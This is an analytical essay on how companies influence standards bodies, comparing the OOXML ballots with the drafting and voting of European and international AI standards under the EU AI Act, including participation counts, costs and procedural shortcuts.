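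The finding is more reassuring about favouritism than about company influence in general. People gain experience by attending meetings and writing contributions for years, usually on an employer's time, so a company that pays for this will eventually have well-qualified candidates. It can also hire people who already have the standing, as Sun did. A test that credits experience to the individual leaves out this influence. The research centre behind the study received money from Qualcomm and Intel, which both take part in standards work, among others, though the result does not obviously favour them. The study also covers who becomes chair, not whether the chair's employer then gets its proposals into the standard.

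### Common methods and rare ones

The most common method in the JTC 1 cases is to submit a finished text. Java, C++/CLI, ODF and OOXML all started from one company's technology. The sponsor's products already fit the text, or nearly fit it, while everyone else has to argue for each change. National bodies do not generally object to this. In the Java ballot, even countries that voted no asked for Sun's specifications, but they objected to Sun's control over them afterwards.

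Companies also choose their forum carefully. Sun moved from JTC 1 to Ecma when the maintenance rules became unfavorable to it, and Microsoft used Ecma for both of its texts. Opponents do the same, as the steel companies did when they took their case from the panel to the annual meeting. Committee posts are another common source of influence. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee that wrote OOXML, and this was not irregular. In these cases, abuse of a post on the scale of Hydrolevel is much less common than holding one.

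Companies openly packed a standards vote in Boston in 1980 and, on a smaller scale, the Swedish and American committees that considered OOXML. Packing requires membership that is quick and cheap to get, a vote on a known date, and a majority that a few dozen people can change. Much standards work offers no such opportunity, because a group settles the text over months or years and votes late or not at all.

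These cases don't establish how often companies use each method, since most became known through a lawsuit or a public quarrel. Packing probably looks more important than it is, because a crowd of new members leaves a membership list and angry opponents. It is harder to detect when an engineer has drafted a clause to suit an employer, because the clause is the only evidence.

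## Who writes AI safety standards, and who votes on them?

National bodies cast the votes on most formal AI standards, as they did on OOXML. They vote in SC 42, the JTC 1 subcommittee for AI, and in JTC 21, a joint committee of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Companies vote directly on many documents in ETSI, a European organisation for telecommunications and other digital standards. The most capable AI models are covered mainly by documents that no organisation's members vote on.

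| Forum | Who decides on the text |
|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies, with one vote each |
| JTC 21 | National bodies, with final votes weighted by population |
| ETSI | Members, including companies, for many documents; national bodies for standards that the European Commission requests |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts draft it and the Commission assesses it |
| NIST, a US government agency | The agency |
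| White House accord with AI companies | No membership vote; a government task force sets the deadlines |

### What counts as an AI safety standard?

AI safety standards set requirements or give guidance on matters such as risk management, robustness, human oversight, testing and quality management. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. The certificate shows that the company has certain processes, which is weaker evidence of safety than a test of its models.

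Other texts deal more directly with the technology. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, or how reliably they work when their inputs vary. A draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, offers only guidance, so an auditor could not fail a company for not following it.

In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Many of these deal with terminology, data formats or environmental impact rather than safety.

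Little of this work is about the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The closest projects are in SC 42. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025) lists drafts on the risks of generative AI, on judging the quality of systems that answer text prompts, and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. SC 42 was also planning to add terms for AI agents to its basic vocabulary. None of the listed projects is specifically about severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with large cyberattacks.

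JTC 21 works mainly on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

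### National votes in SC 42 and JTC 21

SC 42 works much as SC 34 did for document formats. JTC 1 now follows the general ISO/IEC rules, which keep the two approval tests used in the OOXML ballot.

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Danish national body runs its secretariat. Experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and other organisations apply through their national bodies to join its working groups. When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. The working group then addresses the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.

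The same people can shape a country's position in both SC 42 and JTC 21. Luxembourg, for example, has a single mirror committee for the two, with 28 delegates. A company with a seat on it can argue its case on both international and European drafts without joining another committee.

CEN weights formal votes by population, so more populous countries have more influence, according to *How we work*, a page by CEN/TC 278, CEN's committee on intelligent transport systems. Clause 6 of CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) contains the detailed rules.

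A hypothetical ballot shows how much the weights can matter. Ten national bodies vote, and for simplicity, each vote counts in proportion to population. One body represents 80 million people, another 60 million, and the other eight 5 million each, for a total of 180 million.

| Ballot | National bodies in favour | Population in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The eight small countries vote yes and the two large ones no | 80% | 22% |
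| The two large countries and two small ones vote yes | 40% | 83% |
| The same, but one more small country votes yes | 50% | 86% |

The eight small countries would have a large majority if each country had one vote, but they have less than a quarter of the weighted votes. Winning over one more small country adds ten percentage points of support under equal voting and about three under weighted voting. The example illustrates only the weighting, because CEN and CENELEC have their own approval criteria.

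CEN and CENELEC have two sets of voting criteria, according to their *Voting policy*, one for ordinary work and one for work the Commission has requested. They separated the two to comply with a 2022 EU regulation that reserves the main decisions on requested standards for national bodies. Those decisions include whether to accept a request, which projects to start, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

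### How an ISO/IEC text becomes a European standard

According to CEN-CENELEC, part of JTC 21's job is to identify and adopt suitable international standards, including those of SC 42. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN allows European standards to refer to international ones or adopt them in full. The European Commission writes in an online Q&A on AI standards that international standards are preferred in European standardisation where they meet the AI Act's requirements.

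An international text can become a European standard in two ways. JTC 21 can put a finished standard to a European vote, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. The enquiry on adopting that text directly ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. JTC 21 and SC 42 can also develop a standard in parallel, with one leading. SC 42 leads the work on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers how AI systems log events so that people can reconstruct what happened. JTC 21's experts were asked to work through their national bodies on the international ballot for that draft.

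When a text is developed jointly, much of the argument therefore takes place in SC 42, where the United States, China and other countries outside Europe also vote. A European national body that objects only at the European stage may find the wording already settled.

Adoption in Europe does not by itself give an international standard any force under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's requirements for quality management, and the Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those requirements. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard, now EN 18286. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have done much of the necessary work, but the certificate does not give it the legal advantage of following EN 18286.

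### What a company gains by following a harmonised standard

That advantage is the presumption of conformity. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and a harmonised standard turns them into technical detail. Once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The burden is then on the authority to prove that the system does not comply. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

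Companies may still ignore the standard and show in some other way that they comply. But they then have to persuade the authority that their own method is good enough, which costs more and is less certain.

The standards can also determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows this for products that contain high-risk AI only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Where common specifications adopted by the Commission exist, the manufacturer can use those instead.

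These standards therefore carry more legal weight than OOXML did. Governments could still prefer ODF, but an authority that dislikes a harmonised AI standard cannot simply disregard it while its reference remains published. If a company gets a weak requirement into the text and the Commission accepts it, every provider that follows the standard benefits.

### Two requests and two missed deadlines

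The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The request covered ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

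JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline, and the Commission updated the request in June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that the JTC 21 secretariat gave to member state officials, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The Parliament's timeline gives it as August 2025, which is probably a mistake, since that would have left only two months. JTC 21 also missed the August 2026 deadline for everything except quality management.

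The secretariat attributed the delay to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind, the time needed to reach agreement among so many interests, and the fact that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Neither suggested that companies had deliberately delayed the work.

Even so, the delay helped the companies that would have to comply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, when hardly any of the standards would be ready. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules.

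| Rules | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of systems for Annex III uses gained 16 months to comply. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

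In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply once the standards and other support were available, and no later than the two dates that are now law. A company that wanted a later start would have had a reason to slow the committee down, though it could have delayed the rules only until those dates. Parliament and the member states instead fixed those dates as the start. This weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because lawmakers have already postponed the rules once over missing standards and could do so again.

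### The October 2025 shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure to try to recover some of the lost time. Their technical boards, which oversee the work of all committees, first stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects. On 30 September 2025 they decided that every proposal that did not directly serve the Commission's request would have to wait until the requested standards had been through the public enquiry.

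Two larger changes followed at a meeting on 14–16 October. In the first, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which would normally have finished the drafts, would instead receive them "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in the announcement.

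The second change lets CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. In that case, according to the announcement, JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

This last point could matter more than the lost vote. In the ordinary procedure, a national body can comment at the enquiry stage, see how the working group responds, and then decide whether to accept the final text. Under the shortcut, it has to vote before it knows whether anyone will act on its comments. A body that wants important changes is safer voting no at that stage, as the JTC 1 rules advised for OOXML. The OOXML fast track at least gave national bodies a meeting on their comments and a chance to change their votes afterwards.

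ETUC reported that some experts in JTC 21's working groups, whom it did not name, had raised concerns about the decisions. It added that JTC 21's chair had prepared an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. The Commission supported the measures.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in European standardisation, and they stressed that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. Their defence is fair in most respects, because the experts in the drafting group came from the committee itself, the working groups still saw each draft before the enquiry, and a majority of countries could still reject it there.

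JTC 21 may also use the shortcut less than the announcement suggests. The timetable its members saw in November 2025 still included meetings to resolve comments after each enquiry, though with strict time limits, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025). EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, seems to have had its formal vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records that voting on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. But EN 18286 was the most advanced draft, so its vote is weak evidence of how CEN and CENELEC will treat the delayed ones.

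In the summer of 2025, before the boards adopted the package, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the making of AI standards. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

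### One standard finished, the rest in development

EN 18286 sets out how providers of high-risk AI should organise quality management, including documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act. The responsible working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Later that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said the standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. The standard had no legal effect until 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to reference it and the presumption of conformity began.

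All the other requested standards were still in development that month. The table shows the stage each main draft had reached in December 2025, just after JTC 21 revised its timetable. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text |
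| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Two parts, due to enter the enquiry in January and February 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Consultation on a working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Major redraft after the Commission found shortcomings |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Working draft expected within weeks |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft expected within weeks; more contributions needed |
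| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted; enquiry planned by February 2026 |

Some of these drafts have since changed. According to Portail Qualité, prEN 18229 had three parts by July 2026, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's list of major drafts no longer included the planned part on accuracy and robustness.

CEN and CENELEC introduced the shortcuts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. Only one was finished by late October, so they were unlikely to finish the whole set in time. The next deadline is 2 December 2027, when the rules for the Annex III uses begin to apply. Providers need the standards well before then, because they have to build the requirements into their products and the Commission has to review each text before it has legal effect.

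The amended AI Act obliges the Commission to request further standards that would let companies comply with the Act and the EU's product laws together. These would build on the standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

### Where companies vote for themselves

Companies are members of ETSI in their own right and can vote on many of its documents without first persuading a national mirror committee. ETSI has published specifications on the security of AI systems, so membership gives companies a way to influence AI standards.

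It does not lead to the standards in the table above, because the Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission asked ETSI for a harmonised AI standard, the 2022 regulation would leave the main decisions to national bodies there too, though companies could still propose and draft the text.

### Rules without a membership vote

The EU's main text on the safety of general-purpose models is a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Independent experts drafted it with comments from AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. No national body votes on the code. The Commission assesses whether it covers the AI Act's obligations, and must take the "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives.

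The code is about risks that the AI standards largely leave out. One of its commitments concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies have to allocate four kinds of responsibility:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
- owning particular risks
- supporting and monitoring the work on them
- providing assurance that the arrangements function

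They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Even this leaves room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on that single commitment, finds that companies most need clarification on the allocation of responsibilities, and it offers them a detailed checklist. Such guidance is not law, but whoever writes it can influence what companies do.

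The Commission describes the code as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards, and providers can rely on it to show that they meet their obligations. But unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which would leave it to the authority to prove that a provider does not comply. The European Union made this explicit in the 2026 amendment, which also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act.

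The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its best-known example is the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how organisations can identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies and others commented on the drafts, but NIST decided what to publish. ANSI, not NIST, casts the American vote in SC 42.

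In September 2026, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, less than two months after the White House announced the deadline. By comparison, the OOXML fast track, which critics considered far too short, gave national bodies five months for the first ballot alone.

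## Who takes part in AI standards work, and what does it cost?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who write Europe's AI standards. Under their code of conduct, participants who share information from a meeting may not name other attendees or their employers without consent. Members can look each other up on an internal platform, but the European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The available figures come from a campaign group, a doctoral researcher and an internal questionnaire, and they differ on whether companies are in the majority.

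### Three counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, asked the secretariat of JTC 21 for a list of participants and got no reply, so it made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whose involvement other members mentioned in posts, and found a few more through conference pages. *Bias baked in*, which the group published in January 2025, identifies 143 people.

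| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American firms, about as many as civil society had. The representatives of American firms came from only a few companies, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

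Consultants use standards work to attract clients, so they have more reason than most to mention JTC 21 online, but the campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias in who does. Their list was also incomplete. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time, and CEN-CENELEC puts the number at over 300, from more than 20 countries. Several insiders told the campaigners that the list looked accurate, though.

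*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis, has better data for one part of the committee, Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI. Gornet joined through the French national body, which gave access to the group's official register. It listed 218 people, and Gornet looked up where each of them worked. Almost a third came from multinational companies, including the largest technology firms. Three quarters came from the private sector, but that figure includes everyone outside government and universities, even consumer groups. France had 49 people, Germany 25, the United Kingdom 20 and Italy 13.

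In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a third count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

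The Commission did not say how many experts had answered or whom it counted as independent. If it counted consultants as independent, the two results are compatible, because 62% of the people on the campaigners' list were not company employees. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends largely on how one classifies the consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this work, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also cited their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work.

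### The national committees

The national mirror committees matter more for the votes. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts their combined membership at over 1,000 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory was able to obtain membership lists for three countries. Its report *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 56% of members in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft sat on both the French and British committees.

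These figures are a poor guide to who does the work. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. Both are personal estimates, but they fit other interviewees' descriptions of members who register mainly to read drafts early and report to their employers. In groups this small, a company that can spare two or three people full time has influence far out of proportion to its share of registered members.

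### Chairs, convenors and editors

In January 2025 a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia were convenors, or chairs, of some of its working groups, as was a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Each text has an editor, who collects comments and directs the drafting. JTC 21's public progress chart named the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM.

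There are no recent figures for SC 42's membership as a whole. People who sit on both committees told the campaigners that large technology companies were much more dominant on SC 42 than on JTC 21. The campaigners' only figures came from a 2004 study of ISO in general, which is too old and too broad to confirm that claim.

Leadership in JTC 21 is more mixed. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but one expert said much depends on delivery: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group's work includes the one finished standard, EN 18286.

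Companies have also hosted and sponsored meetings. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary, the meeting of all its national delegations, in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Hosting gave Microsoft visibility and goodwill, but nobody has linked it to a change in any text.

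### What a seat costs

National standards bodies usually charge an expert's employer an annual fee. According to Gornet, academics and small businesses are exempt, although some experts had trouble getting the exemption. The standards bodies do not pay experts for their time. National committees generally meet online once a month. JTC 21 usually meets in person every three months for three days, and SC 42 every six months for five days. Some experts spend about two hours a week on the work, while for others it is a full-time job. One expert reported spending 300 hours a year on a single working group.

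A rough calculation of these costs uses the 300 hours for an active expert and assumes four trips a year at €1,500 each. Staff time costs €60 an hour, or about €100,000 for a full-time year, which is what AI companies told Kilian and colleagues they expected to spend on dedicated compliance staff. The calculation also assumes a fee of €2,500 per country, slightly above what the Swedish body charged in 2007, though real fees vary. A passive member spends four hours a month on the national committee and does not travel.

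| Presence | Time | Travel | Fees | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active expert in one country | €18,000 | €6,000 | €2,500 | €26,500 |
| One active expert, plus passive members in nine other countries | €43,920 | €6,000 | €25,000 | €74,920 |
| Ten active experts in ten countries | €180,000 | €60,000 | €25,000 | €265,000 |

For an active expert, the fee is less than a tenth of the cost of taking part, so waiving it does little for a university or small firm that cannot spare the time. The second row shows how cheaply a multinational can extend its reach, since it needs only one person to follow the drafting closely and brief colleagues elsewhere. Even if every fee doubled, a presence in ten countries would cost about as much as one full-time employee.

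According to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, a company also needs a branch in a country to join its national standards body, so a start-up with a single office gets one seat.

In Sweden in 2007, a late joiner paid 17,000 kronor (about $2,250) and had to attend only one meeting. These recruits wanted only a say in the national vote. The closest equivalent in AI standards work is a passive seat, which costs about €5,400 a year on these assumptions, more than half of it for staff time. Active participation costs roughly ten times what the Swedish recruits paid.

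### What academics and small firms say

For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Hélène Herman interviewed 16 members of JTC 21 between April and October 2024, choosing them to reflect the different kinds of participants. The experts agreed that the system was hard to understand and that too few people worked on AI standards.

Newcomers described meetings full of acronyms and document numbers, with no one to explain them. One expert who followed both JTC 21 and SC 42 had up to 11 hours of meetings a week, some of them late at night because SC 42's schedule suited its American secretariat. Some experts admitted to joining two online meetings at once on two computers. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

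Some academic interviewees also felt they were putting their careers at risk, because universities reward publications and standards don't name their writers. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, gives grants for standards work, but applicants can't count on getting one each time, and even well-established experts have been refused.

Small companies can also benefit from standards work. One interviewee who ran a small firm said that early work on a neglected subject had shifted the balance of power between the firm and larger groups and brought in customers. The interviewee also called the work self-serving. If a standard defines a concept that the firm's product already implements, buyers who follow the standard have a reason to choose that product. Critics attribute the same motive to the largest companies, which can act on it in many more committees.

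Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, with 5 to about 4,000 employees. They included Mistral, a French developer of large language models, and Helsing, a defence company. In addition to the cost of compliance staff, companies expected their founders or managers to spend 10 to 20% of their time on standards, a heavy burden for a firm with fewer than 20 employees. One medical technology company expected certification alone to cost more than €200,000. Growing start-ups in several high-risk industries had begun preparing in mid-2023, while younger ones struggled to plan without clear deadlines and guidance.

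A seat on the committee helps firms prepare, because members see the requirements long before publication. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that putting a single standard into practice can take six to twelve months, and JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards. The firms that most need an early start are also the least able to spare someone to attend.

Kilian and colleagues also claim that large American technology and consulting companies often form the majority in standards committees. The campaigners' count does not support that for JTC 21 as a whole, because the roughly 13 people from American companies and all 24 consultants, wherever they were based, make up only 26% of the list. The claim may still be true of some meetings, since one expert recalled being the only European in the room. Kilian and colleagues have interests of their own. Kilian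 runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI association, Ebel works for the same company, and Jäck works for an institute linked to the venture capital firm General Catalyst.

### What companies have sought

The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also the editor for its adoption in JTC 21. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said on the record that the standard did not fit because it covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

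The push failed and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and a company that sells worldwide has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer one standard to two.

Another dispute concerned the meaning of "risk". The expert on both committees said that SC 42's definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profits. The Commission agreed that in ISO/IEC 42001 risk means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Kilian and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. The same expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged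 the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. Committee members used to thinking about risks to a business could settle on such a definition without any company lobbying for it.

Companies have also resisted binding detail. Hallensleben said that many participants preferred best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry at first opposed JTC 21's AI trustworthiness framework, the planned umbrella standard for the Act's requirements, and that the framework survived with the Commission's support.

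There is less evidence that companies coordinate across delegations, but it is credible. Dornier described seeing an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Speakers at meetings are identified only by name and country, so others could easily mistake coordination for independent agreement. Some sources also alleged that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office, but no company or contract has been named.

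Other lobbying is public. In its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German industry association Bitkom asks the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules by 24 months and to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible. Lawmakers eventually granted part of that delay.

Most of this is normal for a standards committee, and companies bring things that other participants lack. They have systems in use, engineers who know how to test them, and often written procedures that can serve as a first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so whoever already has an internal policy can shape the draft. That policy can be the most useful contribution the committee receives and also the one that best suits whoever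 wrote it.

Companies also employ full-time standards experts. *Generative AI and international standardization* observes that these experts know the procedures better and can more easily advance their employer's agenda.

### Trade unions, consumer groups and other civil society

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers a right to representation in European standards work. The Commission funds one organisation to represent each group. The average yearly grants in the table cover all of these organisations' standards work, not just AI.

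| Organisation | Represents | Yearly grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes a working group |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The Commission says EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. Ten active experts would cost €265,000 a year, nearly three quarters of ETUC's grant for work on all standards.

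Other participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms. The Commission says civil society is much better represented in this work than in work on other product safety laws. None of the organisations it names specialises in severe dangers from the most capable models, though JTC 21 has no mandate to write standards on those dangers.

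Civil society groups supply knowledge that most engineers do not have. The AI Act is the first law whose harmonised standards must deal with fundamental rights, and a committee of software specialists is poorly placed to judge what counts as discrimination. One of Gornet's interviewees complained that civil society members knew less about the technology, defended their interests strongly and made consensus slower. The members told the campaigners that they had improved the drafts. Both accounts may well be true, since objections take time to resolve. The groups have sometimes gained support by allying with academics and small companies.

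Sources disagree about whether the four funded organisations can vote. Gornet writes that they have voting rights as associates of CEN and CENELEC, while Corporate Europe Observatory writes that they have none. The latter account fits the decisions that matter most here, because only the national bodies vote on drafts. A union or consumer group can influence those votes by joining a national committee, but it then needs people for each country as well as for JTC 21.

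Their position is even weaker in SC 42, where much of the wording originates. Experts who sit in JTC 21 through a partner organisation rather than a national body have no automatic right to take part at the international level. Dornier estimated that even with that right, following both committees would take twice the resources.

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the committee's experts about participation rules, working methods and governance, as the committee tried to work faster without lowering the quality of the standards.

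## Which of the OOXML methods would work on an AI safety standard?

Most of the methods companies used for OOXML could still work on an international AI standard. Fewer would work in JTC 21, because only European national bodies vote there and the Commission reviews each requested standard before it has legal effect. In the table, "altered" means a company could get a similar result in a different way.

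| Method | What it needed in 2007 | SC 42 and JTC 1 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting a finished text | An outside body with the right to submit | Carries over | Altered |
| Packing mirror committees | Quick, cheap membership and one decisive vote | Altered | Altered |
| Enlisting new countries | Open membership with equal votes | Carries over | Does not carry over |
| Winning over officials | Officials who could overrule the experts | Carries over | Altered |
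| Overloading reviewers | A very long text and a fixed deadline | Altered | Altered |
| Holding editorships and convenorships | Staff with time and experience | Carries over | Carries over, with less effect |

Companies and industry groups already submit finished texts on AI and hold many of the posts. The verdicts on the other four methods are based mainly on the rules and the arithmetic.

### Finished texts from outside

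Microsoft needed a finished text and an organisation entitled to submit it, and such organisations are still easy to find. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025) includes OASIS, the web consortium W3C, the Eclipse Foundation and the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Industry*, more than 115 standards have come through the PAS route. In the same document, JTC 1 promises submitters that the result will not diverge from their text without their consent, so national bodies can reject the text but cannot rewrite it on their own.

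The closest parallel to OOXML is the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a common message format for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Ecma International (2025) published five standards for NLIP in December 2025. DIN's *Information technology* (2026), a project entry from the German national body, dates the start of the ISO/IEC project to 24 February 2026. By May, national bodies were collecting comments on draft international standards. Those three months left no time for the usual working drafts and committee drafts. In SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26641* (2026), the scope of one draft still contains the phrase "a standalone Ecma Standard". Neither DIN nor SFS names the procedure, but it is almost certainly the fast track.

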